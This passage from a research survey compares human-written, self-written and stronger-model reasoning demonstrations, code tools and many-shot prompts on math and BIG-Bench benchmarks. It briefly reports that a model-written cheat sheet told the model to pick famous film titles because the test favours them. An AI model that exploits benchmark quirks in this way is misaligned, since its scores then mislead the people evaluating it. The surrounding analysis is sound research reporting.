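Two results for the harder swap puzzle look odd. QwQ-32B solved 0.5% in Python, and only 2% of its programs ran. Jiang and colleagues limited each answer to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, may well have reached that limit before it finished its reasoning and wrote the program. If so, the 41.5% in words may be too low as well. The other odd result is that the smallest of the three models got the best score in words, 59.5%. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded the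 answers, and generous grading is one possible reason. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the three models.

Training can teach a small model to write better programs for some puzzles. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o solve training problems in all four formats, kept the solutions that ran and gave the right answer, and added 28,060 of them to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. None came from the BIG-Bench puzzles. The trained model solved 100% of the five-object swap puzzles in Python, compared with 3.6% for the standard Qwen2.5-7B. With the constraint solver, it solved 77.6% of the ordering puzzles, up from 64.8%. But its Z3 score on the swap puzzles fell from 34.8% to 2.4%, so the training didn't make it better at writing programs in general.

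### Where the two puzzles stand now

Strong models can solve both puzzles without a program. QwQ-32B solves 100% of each through written reasoning, with no demonstrations or tools, so a program cannot improve its accuracy.

Small models without long reasoning can still improve on these tasks. Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.8% on the ordering puzzle with only the question in its prompt, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 with human-written demonstrations (66.4%). On the swaps it scored 84.8%, compared with 61.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both of Qwen's scores are below those GPT-3.5 Turbo reached with GPT-4's programs, 79.7% and 99.6%. A ready-made tool would probably still help such a model, especially on the swaps, where using it is little more than copying.

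Some small models now do better than Qwen2.5-7B. The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning model that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2026 solves nearly half of a set of AIME problems, and it would probably have little trouble with five swaps or four clues. Jiang and colleagues reported that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had acceptable accuracy in words, but that its accuracy dropped rapidly when it had to write formal code. With the constraint solver, it did even worse than ordinary models of a similar size.

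### Errors that tools add

A model that writes a program can fail in a way that a model working in words can't, because the program may not run. In Jiang and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-7B solved 93.0% of grade-school word problems (GSM8K) in words and 17.1% in Python, and only 21.3% of its Python programs ran. These failures produce an error message, so a system could detect them and fall back on words.

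Errors are harder to catch when the program runs but gives a wrong answer. On the swap puzzle, all of Qwen2.5-7B's Python programs ran, but 96.4% gave a wrong answer. On the three-object version, where guessing scores 33%, the model scored 0.4%. Scores so far below chance suggest that nearly every program had the same fault, such as printing the wrong thing at the end, because random mistakes would leave some answers right by luck.

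Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied a third problem, which arises even when the code runs correctly. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,000 competition-level mathematics problems, chosen because code would help with them but couldn't solve them alone. They ran each model with and without a code interpreter, a built-in tool that lets the model write and run Python while it works on an answer.

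The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 45.1% to 64.4%, but GPT-4.1-mini fell from 30.0% to 28.7%.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues looked at the reasoning only in solutions with the right final answer. They had GPT-5 compare each model's solutions with and without the interpreter and choose the one with fewer errors. On average, it chose the solution without the interpreter 52.4% of the time. With the interpreter, models made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more logical ones, such as unjustified leaps and unsupported assumptions. The gap generally widened the more times a model ran code.

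In a typical case, the problem asks for the smallest value of an expression. The model derives the minimum step by step when it has no interpreter, but when it has one, it uses a program to try many values and reports the smallest one found. The answer is right, but the solution doesn't prove that no smaller value exists.

The average effect is small, and it doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (58.6% of the time for Claude), the two models whose accuracy rose most. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then read 70 solutions, the ten from each model that their automatic measures had marked as most suspicious, and found the problem in 54.3% of them. Because these solutions were chosen for looking suspicious, that figure is a poor guide to how common the problem is overall.

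The five-object puzzles mostly avoid this problem because five books can be ordered in only 120 ways. A program can check every order, which is as good as a proof, but it can never try every value of a real variable.

The finding matters more for traces that a strong model writes for a weaker one. If the source model has an interpreter, its trace may give the right answer without the reasoning, and a receiving model without an interpreter can't imitate a numerical search. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues didn't test this, but they did try to make models reason more while using the tool. They added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 preferred GPT-4.1's new solutions to its old ones 52.7% of the time, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% it scored with no interpreter.

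Training worked somewhat better. GPT-4.1 was trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem, both with the right answer, in which the preferred solution used reasoning and the other relied on code. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points to 27.6%.

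## Human-written demonstrations against ones a model writes for itself

GPT-4 wrote reasoning to help GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model. A model can also write its own demonstrations and then solve the problem with them in its context. Nobody has to write out solutions by hand, but the model's own ability limits the quality of the demonstrations.

### Writing the examples first

In *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models from OpenAI and Google write their own demonstrations. Their prompt gives the problem, then asks the model to recall three or five relevant problems, explain their solutions, and solve the original problem, all in a single answer. It also asks for problems that differ from each other, because some models otherwise repeat the same one.

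In one example, an airline randomly gives three steak meals and three fish meals to a crew of six, and the problem asks for the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 Turbo first wrote three problems about drawing colored balls or marbles without putting them back. In one, 4 of 9 marbles are green, so the probability of drawing two greens is 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/6. The model then solved the airline problem the same way, getting 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

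Human-written demonstrations are usually the same for every question. Here the model writes new ones each time, so a probability question gets probability examples. To separate the effect of tailoring the examples from the effect of who wrote them, Yasunaga and colleagues also tested prompts containing the five human-solved problems most similar to each question.

### The crossover

They ran the comparison on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) with four models from the GPT-3 family, listed here from weakest to strongest:

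| Model | "Think step by step", no demonstrations | Five fixed human-written | Five most similar human-written | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| text-davinci-001 | 6% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| text-davinci-002 | 22% | 43% | 47% | 48% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 54% | 57% | 61% |

The two weaker models did better with human-written demonstrations, while the two stronger models did better with ones they wrote themselves. Yasunaga and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models' inability to write useful examples.

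The upper half of the table is less certain than the lower half. The weaker models solve so few problems that the human-written text leads by only one or two points, and text-curie-001 did equally well with the fixed demonstrations and its own. If the test used all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, none of those leads reaches two standard errors. With the stronger models, the self-written demonstrations beat the fixed ones by 5 and 7 points, or about 2.6 and 3.7 standard errors. Against human-written examples chosen for their similarity to the question, they lead by one point for text-davinci-002, well within the noise, and by four points for text-davinci-003, about two standard errors. So some of the gain came from matching the examples to the question, which is also possible with human-written solutions when there is a large collection to choose from.

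Newer models gained less from writing their own demonstrations. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.7% with fixed human-written demonstrations and 77.8% with its own. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, its score rose from 34.9% to 37.3%.

The number of examples the model wrote made little difference beyond the first two or three. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.1% with one example, 77.0% with two, 77.5% with three, 77.3% with four and 77.8% with five. On MATH, it scored 34.8% with one and between 36.7% and 37.3% with more. With only one example, it did slightly worse than with five human-written ones. Yasunaga and colleagues attribute this to the model relying too heavily on a single example.

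### The BIG-Bench puzzles

The same paper has results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on five BIG-Bench tasks, with three demonstrations in each prompt:

| Task | No demonstrations | Human-written | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction (5) | 35.2% | 36.4% | 41.6% |
| Word sorting | 67.6% | 68.4% | 75.2% |
| Temporal sequences | 44.8% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| Reasoning about colored objects | 61.6% | 62.0% | 68.0% |
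| Formal fallacies | 55.6% | 55.6% | 58.8% |

Human-written demonstrations lead on temporal sequences by only one question out of 250. Model-written demonstrations don't lead by as much as two standard errors on any single task, but their average lead of 4.2 points over all five tasks is slightly more than two standard errors.

The 36.4% for Logical Deduction (5) is surprisingly far below the 66.4% that Cai and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 Turbo with other human-written demonstrations of the same puzzle. It almost equals the 36.8% that GPT-4's reasoning achieved. The model may have changed between the two tests. Cai and colleagues published in May 2023, and Yasunaga and colleagues ran their tests from June to September. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?*, suspect that OpenAI altered even a supposedly fixed version of GPT-3.5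 Turbo on June 27. But if the wording of the demonstrations caused much of the gap, the choice of human writer can matter more than the choice between a human and a model.

### Right examples matter more than relevant ones

A model's own examples can be wrong, and the more closely they resemble a hard question, the harder they are to get right. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to write irrelevant examples instead. It solved 71.5% of GSM8K problems with relevant examples, 75.1% with random mathematics problems, and 75.3% with biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works.

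In a hand check of 50 relevant and 50 random mathematics examples that the model had written itself, 62% of the relevant ones were right, compared with 86% of the random ones. Replacing the answers in the relevant examples with GPT-4's, which were mostly right, raised accuracy on MATH from 37.0% to 44.4%. Replacing them with random numbers instead lowered it from 37.0% to 36.0%.

On five BIG-Bench tasks, relevant examples did help, averaging 63.2% against 60.4% for random examples of the same type. On Logical Deduction (5), the scores were 51.2% and 48.8%. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the BIG-Bench examples were correct, so it is unclear why these tasks differ.

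Li and colleagues examined 40 GSM8K problems, half of which GPT-3.5 Turbo had solved. All five examples the model wrote for itself were correct for 13 of the 20 problems it solved, but for only 2 of the 20 it got wrong. Bad examples may not have caused the failures, since a question that is hard for the model also leads it to write examples that are hard for it. In one case, the model solved the problem even though all five examples had wrong answers. The problem asked when to start baking a cake, and a program that reduced each example's answer to a whole number had turned times such as 5:20 pm into 20. The reasoning before those answers was correct, and that seems to have been enough for the model to solve the problem.

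### Human reasoning that lowers accuracy

The human-written text has problems of its own. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, gave the largest PaLM the same solved examples with and without human-written reasoning. On several language tasks the reasoning made the model worse:

| Task | Answers only | Human-written reasoning | Human-written reasoning, vote over 40 answers |
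|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 85.8% | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| RTE (the same kind of question) | 84.8% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 94.6% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 84.1% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.5% | 74.4% |

One experiment tested how much the wording of the reasoning mattered by keeping the example questions fixed and changing only the reasoning. PaLM wrote up to 1,024 traces for each example, and the researchers discarded those that ended in a wrong answer. They then replaced one human-written trace at a time with a randomly chosen machine-written one. Accuracy varied substantially between replacements, and the machine-written traces often did better than the human ones.

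The last column shows their remedy. The model answers the same prompt 40 times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the traces differ. The most common final answer is used, so an occasional mistake is outvoted. On GSM8K, where wrong answers can be any number and rarely match, the vote added almost 18 points.

With voting, it also made little difference whether a person or a model wrote the traces. When a machine-written trace replaced one of the human-written ones in each prompt and PaLM again sampled its answers, it scored 73.8% on GSM8K and 88.8% on e-SNLI, within a point of its scores with the unchanged prompt. Varying the prompt alone helped much less. With 40 different prompts but only the most likely answer to each, PaLM scored 58.9% on GSM8K.

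Voting over several answers can't correct a mistake that the prompt causes every time. On WiC, a task about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, a GPT-3 model scored 65.5% with answers only and 55.5% with human-written reasoning. Voting over 40 answers left the score at 55.6%. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the human-written reasoning in each prompt with machine-written reasoning, the score rose to 67.6%. On SST-2 and QQP, PaLM did best with no reasoning, even when the prompts with reasoning were combined with voting.

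### From a handful of examples to hundreds

Later models can read much longer prompts, which makes *many-shot prompting* possible, with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations. Few people would write out that many solutions, so the model writes them. It produces several traces for each question with a known answer, and only the traces that reach the right answer go into the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that these demonstrations outperformed ordinary ones across a broad range of prompt sizes, as Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) note in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*. In mathematics, the ordinary demonstrations were human-written solutions.

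Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Few to Many*, examined what drives the gain, though without a human-written condition. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 75 questions with answers from each of 16 BIG-Bench tasks, including seven-object versions of both puzzles:

| Demonstrations | Ordering, 7 objects | Swaps, 7 objects | Average of 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 56.8% | 76.0% | 74.2% |
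| Model's reasoning, right or wrong | 63.0% | 52.5% | 74.1% |
| Model's reasoning, right answers only | 65.8% | 62.3% | 79.6% |
| Best subset of the right ones | 70.2% | 95.8% | 82.1% |

Keeping only the traces with right answers added 5.5 points on average. On the swaps puzzle, however, the checked reasoning did worse than bare answers until a search through 32 subsets found a good selection, which raised accuracy by more than 33 points. Every trace in the pool had a right answer, so a right answer is not enough to make a good demonstration. On the same puzzle, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with the checked reasoning, scoring 92.2% against 63.3% with bare answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 100% with every set of checked reasoning, so selection could not improve its score.

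Long prompts are expensive because the model has to process every example again for each new question. Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read all the examples once and write a "cheat sheet" that covered only the points it found difficult. The sheet and two examples, which show the format, then replaced the full set. They averaged these results over eight BIG-Bench tasks:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
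|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1% | 2,334 |
| 100 or 150 examples | 91.0% | 42,461 |
| Cheat sheet | 90.0% | 2,036 |

The sheet kept three quarters of the gain at a twentieth of the length. Honda and colleagues chose these eight tasks because giving the model many examples had raised scores on them by more than a point in a trial run. On three academic tests, including GSM8K, a long list of examples did not improve GPT-4.1's scores. Better reasoning also doesn't explain all of the gain on BIG-Bench. The sheet for a film recommendation task lists famous titles, such as *The Shawshank Redemption*, to pick when in doubt, because they are often the correct option in that test.

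A person can read and correct a cheat sheet, which is hard to do with 150 examples. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, the sheet included advice to use knowledge of the world, although the right answer was often "ambiguous". Honda and colleagues replaced that advice with a warning against it, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

### When human-written demonstrations have the advantage

The crossover suggests that human-written demonstrations work better when a model can't write good ones itself. This is consistent with an earlier result in text classification. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Self-Generated In-Context Learning* that a demonstration a model wrote for itself was worth about 0.6 of a real labeled one.

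Whether a model can write its own examples depends partly on the prompt. Li and colleagues concluded that human-written examples work better when the model is not strong enough, but the models they tested included text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which did better with self-written examples in Yasunaga and colleagues' table. Li and colleagues' models often lost the required format after writing one example, so they settled for a single example. Yasunaga and colleagues had shown the text-davinci models how to write examples, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

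Choosing the questions carefully can also make up for weaker model-written demonstrations. On a set of arithmetic problems, Zhang and colleagues got 91.7% from text-davinci-002 with human-written demonstrations and 86.2% with the model's own solutions to randomly chosen questions. When they instead grouped similar questions and took one short, simple question from each group, the model's own demonstrations matched or beat the human-written ones on all ten tasks they tried. *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023) reports a similar result for the same model, which scored 49.1% on GSM8K with selected machine-written traces and 46.9% with human-written ones.

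The condition has most trouble explaining the results for Meta's Llama 2 with 34 billion parameters. The model solved 3.9% of 5,000 MATH problems without demonstrations, 7.5% with its own and 7.4% with human-written ones, even though a model that weak should write poor examples. It may have written easier problems that it could solve, or the examples may have helped mainly by showing how to lay out an answer.

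With stronger models, human-written and self-written demonstrations mostly work about equally well. Li and colleagues compared them on five tests each for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the self-written examples ranged from 1.2 points behind to 2.3 points ahead. On one of the five, a set of school science questions, GPT-4 had written the reasoning in the supposedly human demonstrations. For GPT-4, no gap was larger than 1.1 points, so the practical difference is mostly in the work required. People write their demonstrations once, while a model that writes its own for every question has to produce several solved problems before each answer.

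## Demonstrations from stronger models given to recent models

Strong models write demonstrations for themselves about as well as people do, so a demonstration should add something new only if it comes from a model that reasons better than the one receiving it, as GPT-4 did compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Reasoning that Travels*, is the closest later test. It adds a condition that the 2023 test lacked, in which the receiving model gets the same instruction to reason step by step but no demonstrations.

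### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max as source models

Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters received demonstrations from Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model in the same family, and from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The evaluation covered all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K and all 5,000 in MATH.

R1's traces are long even for easy problems. In one GSM8K problem, Kalinda places 4 pieces of a 360-piece puzzle per minute and her mother places half as many, and the question is how many hours they need. Together they place 6 pieces per minute, so they need one hour. R1's solution has about 280 words and goes over the phrase "half as many" twice. Because R1's traces are so long, the prompts had at most four R1 demonstrations, compared with up to eight from Qwen2.5-Max.

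Models usually scored higher with demonstrations from stronger models than with the standard eight, but seldom higher than with no demonstrations. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which solved more MATH problems with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max as demonstrations than with none. Cheng, Pan and colleagues present these scores as charts and describe any gain over no demonstrations as limited.

They also tried seven ways of choosing eight ordinary demonstrations from the training problems. On MATH, nearly every method did worse than giving no demonstrations. On GSM8K, the occasional gains were around 0.2 points, or about three problems.

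Such gains mean little, as a count of errors shows. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters missed 183 GSM8K problems without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but it missed only 91 of the same problems both times. The demonstrations therefore fixed 92 errors and introduced 91 new ones. With Miller's question-by-question method, the standard error of the difference is √(92 + 91) / 1,319, or about one percentage point, so a test of this size could miss a real gain of less than about two points.

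### Right answers marked wrong

Demonstrations seemed to help on GSM8K until Cheng, Pan and colleagues corrected their scoring program. Widely used scoring programs, such as the one in OpenCompass, take the last number in a model's output as its answer. The prompt told the models to put the answer in a box, but some kept writing after the box. In one case a model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program took a later 12 and marked the problem wrong.

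Demonstrations hide this fault because each one ends with a sentence like "So the answer is 6", and a model that imitates this ending puts its answer last, where the program finds it. When the program read the boxed number instead, the score without demonstrations rose above all the others.

To see which part of a demonstration had this effect, they kept the old scoring and blanked out more and more of the text. Accuracy fell at each stage. Demonstrations that kept only the closing phrase still helped somewhat, and fully blank ones gave the same accuracy as no demonstrations. Kojima and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in 2022. Demonstrations taken from a common-sense quiz helped a great deal on mathematics questions that were also multiple choice, but much less on arithmetic problems whose answer was a number.

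The fault inflates the value of demonstrations in any older study that compared them with a bare prompt and scored the last number in the output as the answer. Wei and colleagues' main result is unaffected, because both of their conditions used demonstrations with the same kind of ending. Kojima and colleagues also guard against the fault by using a second prompt that asks for the answer in a fixed form. If Yasunaga and colleagues' scoring had the same fault, correcting it would narrow the gap between their GSM8K scores with and without demonstrations.

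The 2023 experiment compared two sets of demonstrations, so the fault doesn't apply in the same way. But the fault makes loose formatting in GPT-4's traces a more plausible explanation for part of the gap on the ordering puzzle.

### Blanked and shuffled demonstrations

The corrected scores did not show whether the models were learning anything from the demonstrations. Cheng, Pan and colleagues corrupted the worked answers in three ways and left the example questions intact. They replaced half of the tokens with "XXX", replaced every word with "XXX", or put all the words in random order. The shuffled version of the puzzle solution begins "they Kalinda is 6 pieces a read".

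In most cases accuracy barely changed, whether the demonstrations came from R1, Qwen2.5-Max or the standard set. Qwen2.5-72B did as well, and sometimes slightly better, with half of the tokens missing as with the full text. By contrast, in Wang, Min and colleagues' test, scrambling the steps cut the older GPT-3 model's accuracy by about half.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues conclude that strong models ignore demonstrations. Their attention map, which measures how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes, shows that Qwen2.5-7B paid little attention to the demonstrations. But the map in the main text covers one part of one layer on a single problem. "Ignore" is also too strong, since eight demonstrations changed the result on 183 problems for Llama 3.1. The noise tests can't show much about whether a better demonstration would help, because if the intact text doesn't improve accuracy,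 adding noise can't remove an improvement.

### The models that did gain

Even under the corrected scoring, demonstrations markedly improved Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, Llama 2 with 7 billion and the original Qwen-7B, which are all weak or old models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion did best without demonstrations. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 gained and a much smaller one from 2024 didn't. Cheng, Pan and colleagues suggest that newer models have already seen many worked solutions in training.

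GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 was probably among the models that gain. But the weak models in this test got only ordinary demonstrations, so the paper includes no test of a strong model's demonstrations on a weak model.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models 16 to 128 demonstrations of one type of MATH problem. The demonstrations were the solutions that come with MATH, traces from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, or the receiving model's own traces. Each score is an average over five random orders of the demonstrations.

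| Receiving model and task | Demonstrations | MATH's own solutions | Stronger model's traces | Own traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 16 | 83.5% | 86.3% | 83.6% |
| | 32 | 85.2% | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| | 64 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 91.1% |
| | 128 | 86.9% | 81.2% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, geometry | 16 | 23.6% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| | 32 | 22.2% | 34.3% | 35.9% |
| | 64 | 26.0% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
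| | 90 | 32.8% | 33.5% | 36.1% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that a model's own traces work best because they are easiest for it to follow. The table supports this only in part. Qwen3-8B scored higher with the stronger model's traces than with its own at 16 and 32 demonstrations, but lower at 64 and 128. Llama's scores with the two kinds of trace were never more than three points apart, and both were well above its score with MATH's own solutions in every row but the last.

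For this test, the researchers selected only traces of Llama's own that ended in wrong answers. Llama still scored at least as well with these as with the stronger model's traces, so it can't have been learning much from correct solutions. The table has no score for zero demonstrations, so it can't show whether any of the three kinds helped.

### Long traces for reasoning models

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that demonstrations helped five smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's traces, although DeepSeek's researchers had warned that demonstrations might harm reasoning models. The largest of the five, with 32 billion parameters, solved 10.0% of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 with no demonstrations, 56.7% with one short worked example and 43.3% with five.

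The 10.0% is suspiciously low. The prompt without demonstrations contained only the word "Question", the problem and the word "Answer". On MATH, the models often wrote fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning after this prompt. On AIME, the largest model wrote phrases like "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised that model's MATH score from 42.3% to 75.6%, and five demonstrations raised it to 79.0%, so most of the gain was possible without examples.

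An 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama was the only one in the group with a reasonable AIME score to begin with, and its score fell from 36.7% to 23.3% with five demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have helped the other models mainly by making up for a bad prompt.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, used R1's full traces as demonstrations, choosing problems similar to each test question. With no demonstrations, the 7-billion-parameter model from Ge and colleagues' test solved 42.0% of the 2025 AIME, compared with its baseline of 6.7% on the 2024 AIME in that test. Every model did worse with the traces. On AIME, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16% with one trace and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell by 1 to 5% with one and 4 to 8% with three. Some of these models had learned from R1's traces in training,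 so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the cause.

They blame two kinds of mistake. One is that the model fails to adapt a useful method. In their example, the demonstration lists neighboring pairs to rule out any two adjacent choices. The test problem asks for sets of chairs in which no chosen chair has both neighbors chosen, which rules out three in a row. The model wrongly ruled out two in a row, as in the demonstration.

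The other is copying from a problem that only looks similar. The paper's example of this is less convincing. A demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18, and the model does the same in a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. But the two sums must both be 18 in that problem, because the digits add up to 36 and no other possible split gives a difference divisible by 11. The model goes wrong by missing that the last digit must be even.

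Chung and colleagues have broader evidence that choosing demonstrations by similarity can give worse results. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, demonstrations with the most similar questions helped less than those with the least similar ones.

Wang, Liang and colleagues then had the model compare the two problems, note which ideas carry over, and solve the new problem without seeing the demonstration. On AIME, three models scored higher this way than without demonstrations, one of them rising from 42.0% to 48.0%. But the model reads the question three times under this method, and a plain vote over three attempts without demonstrations gave that same model 46.7%. The method beat voting by 1.3 to 2.7 points across the three models, which is less than one problem out of 30.

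### Excerpts and summaries

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, found more benefit in traces after shortening them. They collected about 59,000 traces from Gemini-2-thinking, a Google reasoning model, and gave each receiving model the three that best matched the question. The receiving models were newer than the source model, so this tests whether an older model's reasoning can help a newer one. The table gives scores on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026:

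| Text added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Full traces | 86.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Excerpts of 512 tokens | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Summaries of the key decisions | 88.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Passages from GitHub | 91.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |

GPT-5 solved three more problems with the excerpts, and it gained as much from passages taken from GitHub, a site for sharing code. Full traces lowered all three models' scores on GPQA Diamond by 1 to 3 points.

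Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 20 to 30 points on AIME, more than chance would explain. Part of the reason may be that it ran out of tokens without added text. Each answer was limited to about 16,000 tokens, and in an example that Arabzadeh and colleagues print, all eight attempts without added text broke off mid-sentence. Added text may help a model finish by making it reason more briefly. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) describes such shortening in reasoning models. In Chung and colleagues' geometry test, Qwen3-14B wrote 24% less reasoning with 128 demonstrations than with 16, and its accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.1%. On problems that need long reasoning, the same shortening could hurt accuracy, which might explain some of the losses with R1's traces.

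Most of the gain from adding demonstrations doesn't depend on the reasoning in them, at least for Qwen3-8B. Chung and colleagues replaced the reasoning in every geometry demonstration with the reasoning from the first one, and kept the questions and answers. Going from 16 to 128 demonstrations still raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8.1 points, compared with 9.4 points with the original reasoning. Qwen3-14B kept about half of its gain, 3.6 points out of 6.9.

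The best evidence that machine-written reasoning can help smaller models comes from Arabzadeh and colleagues' tests of four open models on MATH. A cheap model rewrote each reasoning trace as a list of at most seven steps. With these lists, Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 73.6% to 80.4%, and that of Mathstral-7B, a mathematics model, rose from 47.5% to 61.1%. With excerpts of the original traces, the two models scored 74.7% and 45.0%.

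These gains conflict with the 2025 results for the Qwen2.5 family. The difference may come from choosing traces for each question from a very large collection, or the seven-step form may be easier to use. Format could also contribute, because every rewritten trace ends with a boxed answer, while an excerpt from the middle of a trace usually doesn't. A second model reformatted answers that the scoring program couldn't read, which should limit that effect.

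### Beyond mathematics

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, and most of the receiving models are Qwen or Llama models or their derivatives. None of these studies reran the ordering or swap puzzle, so they don't directly update the 2023 result.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared prompts with and without demonstrations on a wider range of tasks, but the demonstrations did not come from a stronger model. Demonstrations rarely changed which tasks benefited from written reasoning. The one exception was a task about allocating people to teams, where the last step toward the answer was complicated to explain in the instructions and clearer in worked examples.

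## A stronger model's reasoning about the same problem

Most recent models gained little from demonstrations, but weak models given a stronger model's reasoning about the same question score almost as well as the stronger model. They could get those scores by copying the last line of the trace, so it is hard to tell whether they used the rest of the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They used seven reasoning models, three as sources and four as receivers, and three tests. The AIME test has 90 problems from the 2024 to 2026 competitions, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MMLU-Pro has ten-option multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, so guessing scores about 10%. ZebraLogic has zebra puzzles, the type closest to the ordering puzzle, and an answer counts only if every entry in the grid of houses and attributes is right.

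The models' own scores, with each one writing its own full trace, were:

| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | source | 84.4% | 81.2% | 96.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | source | 76.7% | 83.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | source | 70.0% | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | receiving | 45.6% | 63.2% | 61.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | receiving | 40.0% | 63.4% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | receiving | 36.7% | 62.0% | 24.6% |
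| Qwen3-0.6B | receiving | 15.6% | 40.7% | 8.1% |

Cheng and colleagues assigned the source and receiver roles by score, so two of the source models have only 4 billion parameters, half as many as the receiving Llama model.

### Complete traces

With a complete trace, the receiving models came on average within 0.17 points of the source model on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, across all twelve pairs of models and both ways of answering. One AIME problem is worth 1.1 points, so the AIME gap is less than one problem. Qwen3-0.6B solves 14 of the 90 AIME problems by itself and about 76 with traces from Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

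Part of the larger gap on ZebraLogic seems to come from formatting. The receiving model has to write out the whole grid in a fixed format, and some answers failed because they didn't follow that format.

A model with 0.6 billion parameters doesn't learn competition mathematics from one prompt, but it can copy the answer from the stronger model's reasoning. If it copies every answer, it makes the same mistakes as the stronger model and gets the same score.

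### When the answer appears

Cheng and colleagues cut each trace into ten pieces and found the first piece in which the source model stated the correct final answer. They also found the first cut at which each receiving model got the problem right. If that cut came before the source model stated the answer, the receiving model can't have copied the answer.

The next table shows how often that happened, among problems that the source model solved and the receiving model got right at some point:

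| First correct answer came before the leak | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving model had to answer at once | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
| Receiving model could continue reasoning | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

On AIME, 94.5% of the first correct forced answers came at or after the point where the answer appeared in the trace. In one problem, the source model first stated the answer 70% of the way through its trace. Before that point, all the receiving models that had to answer immediately were wrong, and then several became right at the same cut. When the same models could continue reasoning, some were right at much earlier cuts, which differed between models.

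The accuracy curves are further evidence of copying. With Qwen3-4B as the source, the four receiving models had almost the same AIME score at every cut when forced to answer without reasoning further, although their own scores range from 16% to 46%.

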